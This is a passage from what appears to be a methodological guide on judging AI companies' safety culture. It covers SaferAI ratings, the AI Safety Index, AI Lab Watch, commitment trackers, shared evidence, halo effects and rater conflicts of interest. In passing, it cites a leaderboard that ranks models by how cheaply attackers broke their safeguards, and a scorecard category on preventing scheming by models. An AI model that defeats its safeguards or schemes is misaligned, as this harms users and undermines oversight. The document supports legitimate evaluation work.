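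However, only one person scored each item from scratch. Reviewers who start from a colleague's score are likely to end up close to it, so their agreement doesn't show how closely two people working separately would have agreed. As with the Index, the rating's reliability is therefore unknown. An evaluator who only needs the culture scores could check their reliability by having a second person score the three culture criteria for all twelve companies without seeing SaferAI's numbers, which would take only 36 judgements.

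SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including research papers. SaferAI later switched to rating frameworks alone, partly because the first method favored companies that publish a lot. The 2024 scores therefore aren't comparable with later ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. The scores here come from the earlier study, which assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic has since replaced. Anyone using the ratings as a criterion should take the current scores from SaferAI's website and record which version of each framework those scores cover.

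### The risk-culture criteria

Culture carries 10 percent of the weight in governance, or 2.5 percent of the overall score. It consists of three equally weighted criteria, and the checklist for each one is short:

- **Tone from the top:** the framework includes language that makes clear the company is strongly committed to managing risk.
- **Risk culture:** the framework includes a commitment to build a strong risk culture, or components of one, such as risk training, safety drills and regular updates.
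- **Speak-up culture:** the framework includes clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to a culture in which employees speak up about non-compliance.

The table gives the scores from the study's appendix, with the overall scores from its main results.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture average | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | 34% |
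| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% | 24% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% | 18% |
| Amazon | 50% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
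| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% | 8% |

According to the study's text, nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture. The appendix shows eight, because Google DeepMind scored 25 percent there. The two parts of the study also differ elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's governance score is 35 percent in the main results and 39 percent in the appendix. The appendix totals follow from the criterion scores, so they are safer to use.

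NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture, with 75 percent. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs, and holding regular safety drills. These are sensible commitments, and nuclear plants do many of the same things. But the score depends only on the framework's text, so NVIDIA would still get 75 percent if it cancelled every drill and left the document unchanged, and another company could run weekly drills and score zero because its framework never mentioned them.

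SaferAI's scale is worded as though it measured implementation. A score of 75 means that "implementation appears thorough", although the scorers read only the frameworks and could not see how anyone implemented them. News reports can add to the confusion. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described a score of 100 percent as meaning that a company had put measures into practice in exemplary fashion. Elsewhere in the study, Stelling and colleagues warn that they may overrate companies that don't do what they promise and underrate those that have good practices but document them poorly.

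They also give a reason to be wary of NVIDIA's result in particular. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five they regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). One explanation is that the companies outside that group have good ideas the leaders could borrow. Another is that they face less pressure to carry out what they write, so they can more easily make ambitious commitments.

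xAI is the clearest case of the gap between promise and practice. It has the second-highest culture average of the twelve. Yet xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence in 2026 that the company had a meaningful safety team.

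The three criteria don't agree closely either. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, scored 90 percent for speak-up culture and 0 percent for risk culture, while NVIDIA scored 10 and 75 percent. Across all twelve companies, the rank correlation between these two criteria is only 0.29, too low to distinguish from chance with so few companies. If both reflected one underlying quality, they should match more closely. More likely, each score depends on whether the framework's drafters happened to include a paragraph on the subject. An evaluator should therefore keep the three scores separate rather than average them into a measure of "culture".

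### What documents are good for

These documents are still useful because outsiders can check a written promise, unlike a chief executive's assurance that everyone cares about safety. California's SB 53 has also begun to give such promises legal force. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million when they violate their own, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Employees can also use the documents to hold their employer to its promises. In the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic committed to let staff report violations anonymously and to protect them from retaliation, so an employee who suffered for making a report could cite that commitment.

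An evaluator can also use a company's documents to write survey questions. If the company has promised safety drills, the evaluator can ask staff, "Have you taken part in a safety drill in the past twelve months?" If it has promised an anonymous channel, the evaluator can ask whether staff know how to reach it and would trust it. A high SaferAI score combined with survey answers showing that staff don't know about these measures would be strong evidence of a safety culture that exists only on paper, which neither source could provide alone.

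The main weakness of a document is that the company can rewrite it. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the level of risk depends on what every frontier developer does. That may be a good argument, but anyone who had treated the old pledge as binding would have misjudged how long it would last. Companies may also promise less if a law fines them for breaking their own promises.

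But labs' revisions to their safety frameworks are also public, and may reveal more about their priorities than any single version does. Stelling and colleagues compared two 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In the later one, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped its commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind named three councils that oversee safety decisions in the second version of its framework, but referred only to an "appropriate governance function" in the third. Neither company clearly justified its changes, whereas Anthropic published its reasoning at length. An evaluator could record each change, whether it weakened a promise, whether the company explained it, and how soon a major release followed. This would be a behavioural indicator, since it counts what companies do. It would still miss stricter safety practices at a company that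 was cutting back its written framework.

### A discontinued scorecard

AI Lab Watch (2025) came closer than SaferAI to judging what labs do. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher worried about existential catastrophe from AI, built it alone. He listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety and scored seven companies on public evidence that they were taking them. The 13 July 2025 version used seven categories.

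| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming by models | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
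| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Meta scored 5 percent, xAI and Microsoft 3 percent each, and DeepSeek 1 percent. These four of the seven companies are within four points of one another, so their order is nearly meaningless. No category covers culture. A lab's support for safety research might reflect its priorities, but a rich lab can fund research generously and still treat its internal critics badly.

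Stein-Perlman never put much weight on the scores. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the rebuilt site, says "I don't feel great about the numbers" and describes the project mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though he left open the possibility of returning or handing it on. His related site on companies' safety claims dates from the same month. An evaluator can still use the scorecard as a record of mid-2025, but comparing it with a survey from late 2026 would not separate disagreement from change over time.

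### Openness and kept promises

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose about their models. Its researchers score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which cover topics such as the data and computing power used in training and how people use the finished product. The first two editions appeared in October 2023 and May 2024. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the second edition to 40 in the third, published in December 2025.

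Openness isn't the same as safety culture. A company may conceal its training data to avoid lawsuits or keep an advantage over rivals, while its engineers argue freely about risk internally. The index is more useful for testing whether a culture instrument's agreement with a safety rating is misleading. If the instrument matches the transparency scores as closely as it matches the safety rating, the instrument and the rating may both be giving higher scores to companies that publish more.

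Commitment trackers measure whether a company has kept its promises. This is closer to measuring culture, because a promise often becomes inconvenient later, and what a company does then shows how it weighs safety against other goals. The most detailed tracker is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen companies signed eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies.

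OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The six signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17 percent in that area, and 11 of them scored zero.

Those zeros show the problem with the method, which counted silence as failure. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the commitment, and they left out press reports and leaks. Yet only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company with excellent security could reasonably decide not to describe it to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues recognise this, and argue that companies could usually disclose more without harming themselves.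 Still, the scores measure publicly documented compliance, and some companies may have kept promises that they never wrote about.

One indicator, whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, comes close to measuring culture. Researchers could ask staff nearly the same question in a survey, for example whether a safety team's objection has ever delayed a launch. The study relies instead on the company's own publications, which are unlikely to describe a safety team being overruled.

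The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, runs a tracker for a different set of promises. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies pledged, among other things, to publish safety frameworks, and the tracker records whether they have. Much of this is easy to verify. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve signatories that had published a framework and six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish one in full. Failing to keep a public pledge for two years is a bad sign, but a thin document satisfies the pledge almost as well as a thorough one. The tracker is therefore better at identifying poor performers than at ranking the rest.

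### The AI Whistleblower Initiative as a rater

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which runs the anonymous staff survey described earlier, also supported the research behind the AI Safety Index's indicator on the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies. That indicator compares each policy with international best practice and with the particular needs of AI safety. A separate indicator covers how much of the policy and its results the public can see. The initiative doesn't publish a ranking of its own.

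This is the closest any of these ratings comes to measuring staff protection, and the subject suits expert review. A lawyer can tell from a policy's text whether it covers contractors or protects someone who goes to a regulator, but not whether employees believe it.

The Index doesn't grade policy quality separately, so an evaluator who wants numbers would do better to score the full whistleblowing policies directly than to use SaferAI's speak-up scores. Those scores cover what a company says in its framework, and a company may keep its whistleblowing policy elsewhere. That could explain why OpenAI, which has a published policy, scored only 10 percent. If the evaluator also uses the Initiative's staff survey as a culture measure, someone other than the Initiative should score the policies, so that the two measures being compared don't come from the same organisation.

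### Newer scorecards

Most of the newer scorecards test models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced a leaderboard from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, that ranks models by how much it costs an attacker to break their safeguards. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December on another tracker, which compares how models behave as autonomous agents. Either could be used alongside the safety benchmarks as a discriminant check.

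eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 UC Berkeley review of risk management at companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Risk management is again mostly a matter of stated procedure, so the review belongs with SaferAI's ratings. An evaluator who would rather start from the policies than from someone else's scores can use METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes what the policies have in common, such as conditions for halting development, how often companies test their models, and internal and external oversight.

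### Choosing a rating

The table matches each rating with the part of a culture instrument it could fairly test.

| Rating | What it could stand for | What to compare it with | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall score | Stated policy | Whether staff know what the policy requires and who decides | Companies can rewrite the policy |
| SaferAI, culture criteria | Promises about culture | Whether staff have seen the promised training, drills and channels | Says nothing about whether anyone keeps the promises |
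| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Openness | Whether staff think the company is candid with outsiders | Much of it concerns data and computing power |
| Wang and colleagues | Kept promises | Whether staff think the company does what it says | Evidence ends in 2024, and silence counts as failure |
| Seoul tracker | Kept promises | The same, but only to pick out poor performers | A thin document can satisfy the pledge |
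| AI Whistleblower Initiative's policy research | Staff protection | Whether staff know the reporting channels and would use them | No separate published score |
| AI Lab Watch | Safety work in mid-2025 | Whether staff think safety work gets enough resources | No longer maintained |

Limited coverage further narrows the choice of ratings. Only five of the nine labs in the AI Safety Index appear in SaferAI's study, because the other four had no framework to score. Only four of the nine signed the White House commitments, and even a perfect match between two rankings of four labs would occur by chance one time in 24. So these ratings are more useful for checking answers about a particular lab than for calculating correlations. If a lab has promised drills and 80 percent of its engineers have never taken part in one, that result is informative even without data from other companies.

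## Tracing the evidence that ratings and culture measures share

Suppose an evaluator scores labs for safety culture partly by counting resignations over safety, and the scores match a rating whose graders read about the same resignations. The match proves very little, because it would have appeared even if everyone who resigned had left for better pay. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. The criterion, here the rating, partly reflects something other than what it should measure, in this case the same evidence that went into the evaluator's scores. Before collecting new data, the evaluator can estimate how serious the problem is by listing the evidence behind the scores and the rating and checking how much of it they share.

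### Listing the inputs

The list for the instrument should contain every item that affects its score, the weight of each item, and the facts about each lab that the scorers used. The list for the rating should contain the same things. This is fairly easy for the AI Safety Index, because the Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence sheets that its reviewers read. The evaluator then gives each of the instrument's items one of three marks:

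- Same item: the rating's graders read the same fact.
- Same event: the graders read about something else that came out of the same event. One side might count a resignation, for example, and the other an open letter that the same person signed a month later.
- Independent: nothing the graders read traces back to the same event.

The table does this for an invented but plausible instrument with five equally weighted items. The criterion is the Index's evidence on reporting culture, meaning whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear.

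| Item in the instrument | Weight | Matching evidence in the Index | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures over safety | 20% | Departures linked to how the company governs safety | Same item |
| Non-disparagement terms | 20% | Use, scope and enforcement of these agreements | Same item |
| Leadership statements | 20% | Signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent | Same item |
| Published whistleblowing policy | 20% | None directly, but OpenAI published its policy after a dispute that the Index records | Same event |
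| Staff survey | 20% | A place for survey results, with nothing in it | Independent |

The shared items' weights add up to 60 percent if the evaluator counts only those marked "same item", and 80 percent if the whistleblowing policy is included. If the criterion is the governance grade, the shared portion is 80 percent on either count, because two other indicators in the governance domain grade whistleblowing policies directly, which makes the policy a "same item" too.

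The evaluator should also work out what share of the rating's evidence the culture measure uses. This instrument uses three of the Index's six kinds of evidence on reporting culture.

These counts show how much agreement the overlap could produce by itself. Imagine that every item varied between labs purely at random, by the same amount, and had no connection to culture or to any other item. An instrument with *m* items and a rating with *n* items, *k* of them shared, would still correlate at

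k / √(m × n).

Here that is 3 / √(5 × 6), or about 0.55, so an evaluator who found a correlation of 0.55 would have no reason yet to think that either the ratings or the culture measure reflected culture.

The stated weights can also understate the problem, because an item only affects the ranking if labs score differently on it. Suppose scores typically vary between labs by 20 points on each of the four public items and by 10 points on the survey. Multiplying each item's 20 percent weight by its spread gives 4 for each public item and 2 for the survey. The survey then accounts for 2/18 of the variation, or about 11 percent, rather than 20 percent.

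Even the survey may not be fully independent, since staff read news about their employer. That news probably affects answers about the respondent's own experience, such as "What happened the last time you raised a safety concern?", less than answers about the company in general.

Two measures can also lack the same evidence. The July 2026 sheet has nothing on DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, and an instrument that relied on public facts would have nothing on them either. If both measures counted missing evidence against a lab, they would agree on these three of the nine labs without any evidence about them. Marking these items as missing avoids this.

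### Ratings that borrow from one another

Comparing the instrument with several ratings may not solve the problem, because the organisations behind them use one another's work. Agreement with the Index, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI's) work on whistleblowing would therefore not count as three fully independent confirmations.

The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators in its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and uses evidence SaferAI supplied, but its own reviewers now do all the scoring. In July 2025, SaferAI itself analysed the frameworks for the Index. For the existential safety domain, the institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research and adds newer work and companies missing from the list.

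The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, uses the Index in turn. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes a review that used Index data to check the claims in OpenAI's whistleblowing policy against reported practice. *AI Companies*, an AIWI campaign page that rates how open labs are about their whistleblowing systems, cites the Index as evidence that most labs keep their policies private. The page lists the Future of Life Institute among the campaign's supporters. SaferAI also uses evidence from another rater. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the point that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded capability thresholds that xAI had included in a draft of its safety framework but removed from the final version.

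The organisations disclose most of this borrowing, and none of it is improper. How much it matters depends on what they borrow. Raters who use the same criteria can still reach different answers. If they also use the same evidence, any error or gap in it affects all their ratings. If one rater borrowed another's scores, their ratings would agree automatically.

For example, SaferAI's overall scores and the Index's 2026 grades for safety frameworks give almost the same ranking of the five labs they both cover, with a correlation of 0.9. The only difference is that SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. Because the two teams shared criteria and evidence, their agreement means less than it would if they had worked separately, and an evaluator should count the two ratings as little more than one.

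### One dispute in many ratings

The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements shows how widely reports of a single event can spread. Several key people left the company that May, and outsiders could only guess why, because former employees weren't talking. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the explanation that Kelsey Piper published in Vox. The agreement for departing staff banned them for life from criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all the equity they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars, according to the passage from Piper that Willison (2024) reproduces.

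Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman apologised, said he was "genuinely embarrassed", and answered questions from staff at a meeting with other executives. By 23 May OpenAI had removed the wording from its standard exit contract and was releasing most former employees from their obligations. According to Quartz, the release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

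In June current and former staff published the "Right to Warn" letter, in which they criticised the equity terms and asked for a right to disclose risks without retaliation. In July anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally stopped staff from alerting regulators. In October OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy.

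| Rating | What it records | Likely effect on OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, reporting culture, July 2025 | The exit terms, the open letter and the SEC complaint, as separate entries | Lowers it |
| AI Safety Index, reporting culture, December 2025 and July 2026 | A one-sentence recap | Lowers it |
| AI Safety Index, policy transparency | The whistleblowing policy that OpenAI published after the dispute | Raises it |
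| AI Safety Index, policy quality | 7 out of 10 for stating that non-disparagement terms can't block safety reports | Raises it |
| AIWI, transparency rating | The only one of six companies with a public policy | Raises it |
| AIWI, 2026 policy review | A revised policy, expanded from 3 pages to 13 | Raises it |
| SaferAI, speak-up culture | A reference to the policy in OpenAI's safety framework | Raises it slightly |

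The dispute affects three of the four governance indicators in the Index. A reviewer counting entries in the July 2025 reporting culture sheet alone would have counted it three times. The dispute also raises some scores and lowers others. An instrument that marked OpenAI down for its exit terms would agree with the Index's evidence on reporting culture and disagree with AIWI's transparency rating, even though all three partly reflect the same dispute. For each item marked "same event", the evaluator should also note whether the event raises or lowers each score. Otherwise, two measures could look independent only because one event pushed them in opposite directions.

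Later editions of the Index still mentioned the dispute. The December 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), reduced the July 2025 entries to a sentence about resignations, exit terms and the open letter. The July 2026 sheet repeated that sentence, so its reviewers were reading a summary of a summary. The same recap also kept a line that there had been no known retaliation at OpenAI since summer 2025, directly below the new entry on the executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026.

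The Index gives double weight to evidence from the last 24 months, which should gradually reduce the dispute's influence. The original revelations were just over two years old by 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for the July 2026 edition. But news coverage can bring an old event back to reviewers' attention. When OpenAI revised its whistleblowing policy in January 2026, The Information reminded readers of the exit terms.

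Recaps can also lose context. The July 2025 sheet records that, soon after the OpenAI revelations, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had also been putting non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and had begun to remove them. The later sheets mention only that Anthropic publicly gave up the clauses, and they date the announcement to July 2024 instead of June. The two cases differ because OpenAI's terms threatened equity people had already earned. But a reviewer who read only the recap would not learn that both companies had used such clauses, or that Anthropic's good mark and OpenAI's bad one probably came from the same burst of public attention.

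The agreements also affected how much evidence existed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that tried to identify which former employees were free to speak, counted seven people who had publicly said the terms didn't bind them. Until the dispute, a culture measure and an outside rating that both relied on public criticism would have missed the same complaints, and both could have indicated that OpenAI had few.

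### The halo effect

A reviewer who remembers the dispute may also mark OpenAI down on unrelated matters. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression of an organisation, good or bad, influences the judgement of each of its qualities.

The classic example from business is *Fortune* magazine's annual survey of corporate reputation, which covers social responsibility and how well a company manages people as well as its finances. Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortunes Most Admired Companies*, showed that companies' earlier financial results heavily influenced their ratings. Some of the link could be genuine, since good management may produce both profits and satisfied staff. But researchers had been using the ratings as evidence about non-financial qualities, and Brown and Perry concluded that researchers first had to remove the effect of past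 financial results.

They predicted each company's rating from its past financial results and kept only the difference between the actual rating and the prediction. An evaluator could do the same for labs, using general reputation in place of profit. Suppose that a lab whose reputation is one standard deviation above average typically gets a rating 0.8 standard deviations above average. If such a lab actually gets 1.1, reputation doesn't explain the remaining 0.3. The evaluator would also do this for scores on the culture instrument, then compare the two remainders.

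Collins's *Assessing business performance* gives an example of the halo effect. For many years Apple ranked first on all nine attributes in *Fortune*'s poll of the most admired companies, though it seems likely that some company was better than Apple on at least one of them. Collins argues that people asked nine questions "just give their general impression nine times".

Judgements of culture seem especially prone to this, because they are vague enough to fit whatever else people know about a company. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) recounts how *Fortune* ranked Dell first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005, and how commentators were blaming complacency and hubris two years later, when its performance was slumping. Dell's culture may have got worse in those two years, but commentators who knew that sales were falling had a reason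 to look for faults, and they might have called the same habits confidence if sales had been rising.

Halo may also affect ratings of AI labs. Anthropic leads five of the Index's six domains, but we can't tell from the published grades whether that reflects halo or better performance on most of them. Halo can affect both a culture measure and an outside rating even when the two share no facts. An interviewer who thinks of a lab as the responsible one may score an ambiguous answer generously, and a reviewer with the same impression may do the same with an ambiguous policy.

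### How much agreement reputation can produce

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that each lab's scores depend on its true culture, its public reputation, and noise:

instrument = 0.3 × culture + 0.7 × reputation + noise

rating = 0.3 × culture + 0.8 × reputation + noise

All four quantities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Culture and reputation are independent, and each noise term is independent of everything else. Each multiplier, called a loading, is therefore the correlation between a score and one of its components. For example, the instrument has a correlation of 0.3 with culture and 0.7 with reputation.

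To find the correlation between the instrument and the rating, multiply the two loadings on each shared ingredient and add the results:

(0.3 × 0.3) + (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.09 + 0.56 = 0.65.

Nothing else contributes to the correlation, because the noise terms are unrelated and culture is unrelated to reputation. Reputation accounts for 0.56 of the 0.65, or 86 percent, though many evaluators would be pleased with a correlation of 0.65. An instrument that ignored culture and loaded 0.7 on reputation would correlate with the rating at 0.56, and nine labs are too few to distinguish it from this one.

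The next step is to ask how well the two would agree among labs with the same reputation. Statisticians call this the partial correlation:

(0.65 − 0.7 × 0.8) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.09 / √(0.51 × 0.36) ≈ 0.21.

The top line subtracts the agreement that comes from reputation, which leaves 0.09. The bottom line adjusts for both scores varying less once reputation is fixed. Reputation accounts for 49 percent of the variation in the instrument and 64 percent of the variation in the rating, leaving 51 and 36 percent. The bottom line is therefore less than 1, and dividing by it raises 0.09 to 0.21.

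So there is some real agreement about culture here, but it is weak, and an evaluator would have almost no chance of detecting it. An 80 percent chance of finding a partial correlation of 0.21 at the usual 5 percent significance level would require roughly 175 labs, and the Index covers nine.

Correcting for reputation can mislead the evaluator if reputation is measured badly. The evaluator might measure it by averaging ratings from people who know the labs only from the news. If half the variation in that average were noise, the same formula would give 0.52 instead of 0.21, because much of reputation's influence would remain in both scores. The evaluator would believe that influence had been removed and report an agreement more than twice the true figure. Keeping reputation out of the scores from the start is therefore better than correcting for it afterwards.

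### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is to drop the shared items before comparing. For the five-item instrument, that would leave only the staff survey. A shorter instrument is noisier. If five equally good items together had a reliability of 0.8, one of them alone would have a reliability of about 0.44. The comparison would also test only the survey, so good agreement would not show that the other four items were worth including.

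The evaluator could instead drop the shared items from the rating, which keeps the instrument whole. Someone then has to regrade the labs, though, and neither version removes the halo effect.

Hiding each lab's name from the scorers addresses halo in principle. An assistant would remove the names of companies, products and people before anyone scored the evidence. This should work reasonably well for interview answers, since an engineer's account of a delayed release could come from almost any lab. It would work badly for famous events, because anyone who follows AI would recognise a company that threatened to cancel former employees' equity. The assistant could write only that "a lab restricted criticism by departing staff", but that would hide how severe the restriction was. Asking the scorers to guess each lab would be a sensible precaution. With nine labs, random guesses would be right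 about one time in nine, so a much higher success rate would mean the blinding had failed.

An evaluator could also separate the periods by running the survey first, then comparing it only with a rating of later events. The two scores could then no longer draw on the same recent facts, although reputations last for years and could still affect both. The main drawback is that very little new evidence appears in any one period. Without its recaps, the July 2026 sheet on reporting culture has entries only for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba have only recaps, and the other three labs have nothing. An evaluator who separated the periods strictly would have to wait for several editions, and by then the culture itself might have changed.

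The best remedy is to get evidence from inside the labs, because it is the only one that adds information instead of removing it. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose, for example, could read records of how a lab handled safety concerns that never became public. Even a few anonymous comments can reveal things that no public document would. One respondent to AIWI's survey of AI insiders expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The Index's evidence on retaliation consists mostly of dismissals and court cases, so it would miss this kind of treatment.

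But labs control access to inside evidence, and those with the most to hide may refuse access. The halo effect can also influence staff. CFO describes a 2003 University of Maryland study which found that financial performance predicted employee satisfaction better than satisfaction predicted performance. People at a lab with a successful product and rising equity may feel good about everything, including safety. Asking staff what happened on particular occasions and comparing their answers with internal records should help. For example, if most engineers say that managers welcome safety objections, the evaluator can check how often an objection has changed a release date.

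### When a departure is real evidence

A good objection to removing shared evidence is that doing so can discard some of the best evidence available. People may resign because a lab's safety culture is bad, in which case the resignation affects both the instrument and the rating because both are detecting culture. It would be odd, for example, to leave Jan Leike's resignation out of a measure of safety culture. Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, and when he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

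The model above treats culture and reputation as independent, so this difficulty doesn't arise there. But labs with better cultures probably have somewhat better reputations. If the two correlate at 0.5 and the loadings stay the same, the correlation between instrument and rating rises from 0.65 to about 0.88. The additional 0.225 comes from the link between culture and reputation and can't be assigned to either alone, so it would be wrong to treat all of it as contamination or all of it as evidence of culture.

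If departures reflect culture, the instrument should count them, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean the check should. When the instrument and the rating both record a resignation from the same news reports, they will agree about it whatever caused it, so their agreement can't show that culture was the cause. The evaluator can keep departures in the published score and calculate its agreement with the rating both with and without them. If agreement falls from 0.8 to 0.3 without departures, the evaluator should tell readers that the result depends on how one interprets a few resignations.

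Departures belong in the check when there is separate evidence about why people left. Such evidence is often mixed. Ilya Sutskever, who led the same team as Leike, left at the same time to start a competing company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, claims that OpenAI fired him for sending the board a memo about security gaps, while OpenAI says it was for leaking confidential information. When Miles Brundage left in October 2024, his farewell message acknowledged that some colleagues thought speaking up had serious downsides. He added that people almost always overestimate these downsides, a view that a count of departures would not capture.

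Departures that become public are also an unusual sample. Reporters cover the resignation of a well-known researcher but rarely that of a junior engineer, and people bound by non-disparagement terms may leave without giving a reason. A large lab will also have more departures than a small one, even if its staff are no more likely to leave. The lab's own personnel records would help with most of these problems. Suppose they showed that safety researchers were leaving at twice the rate of other researchers with similar pay and outside offers, and that those who left independently of one another gave similar reasons in confidential exit interviews. The evaluator would then have good reason to treat the departures as an effect of culture. If the instrument used those records and the rating used press reports, agreement between the two would be much stronger evidence than if both used the same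 press reports.

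## Checking who the raters are and who pays them

Raters with good evidence can still grade unfairly. They may own part of a lab, work for one, or campaign for something that one lab supports and another opposes.

Critics of raters often confuse conflicts of interest, known viewpoints and bias. A conflict of interest is a tie, such as a shareholding, that gives a rater a reason to favour or punish a lab. A known viewpoint is a public position, such as support for a pause in AI development. Neither proves that any grade is wrong. To demonstrate bias, an evaluator has to show that the tie or viewpoint led the rater to grade some labs higher or lower than the evidence supports.

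The evaluator can start with the same six checks for every rater.

| What to check | Where to look | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | Accounts, tax filings, grant databases | Someone with a large stake in a lab pays much of the budget |
| Investments | Funding announcements, directors' disclosures | A director owns part of a rated lab |
| Paid work | Acknowledgements in labs' documents | The rater helped to write a document that it then scored |
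| Campaigns | Press releases, open letters | Labs get credit for joining the rater's campaign |
| Reviewers' positions | Biographies, signatures, lawsuits | A reviewer leads a group in a legal dispute with a rated lab |
| Choice of indicators | The rating's methodology | One organisation picks the questions, the evidence and the judges |

### What payment by the rated company does

The best evidence about how payment affects ratings comes from other industries. Investors used to pay for bond ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P began charging them too, its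 ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise came from bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or were of lower quality, where S&P had the most to gain from generous ratings.

Raters may also favour companies that pay their owners for other services. Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, studied two firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance. After Moody's and S&P bought them, the two firms gave higher ratings to companies already paying the new owners for credit ratings.

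Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how large the distortion can get. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) put the true figure at 59 percent. In their experiment, they assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

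No lab is known to pay for its grade in any of the ratings covered here. These findings apply more directly to the private audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, if labs choose and pay their own auditors.

### The Future of Life Institute's money

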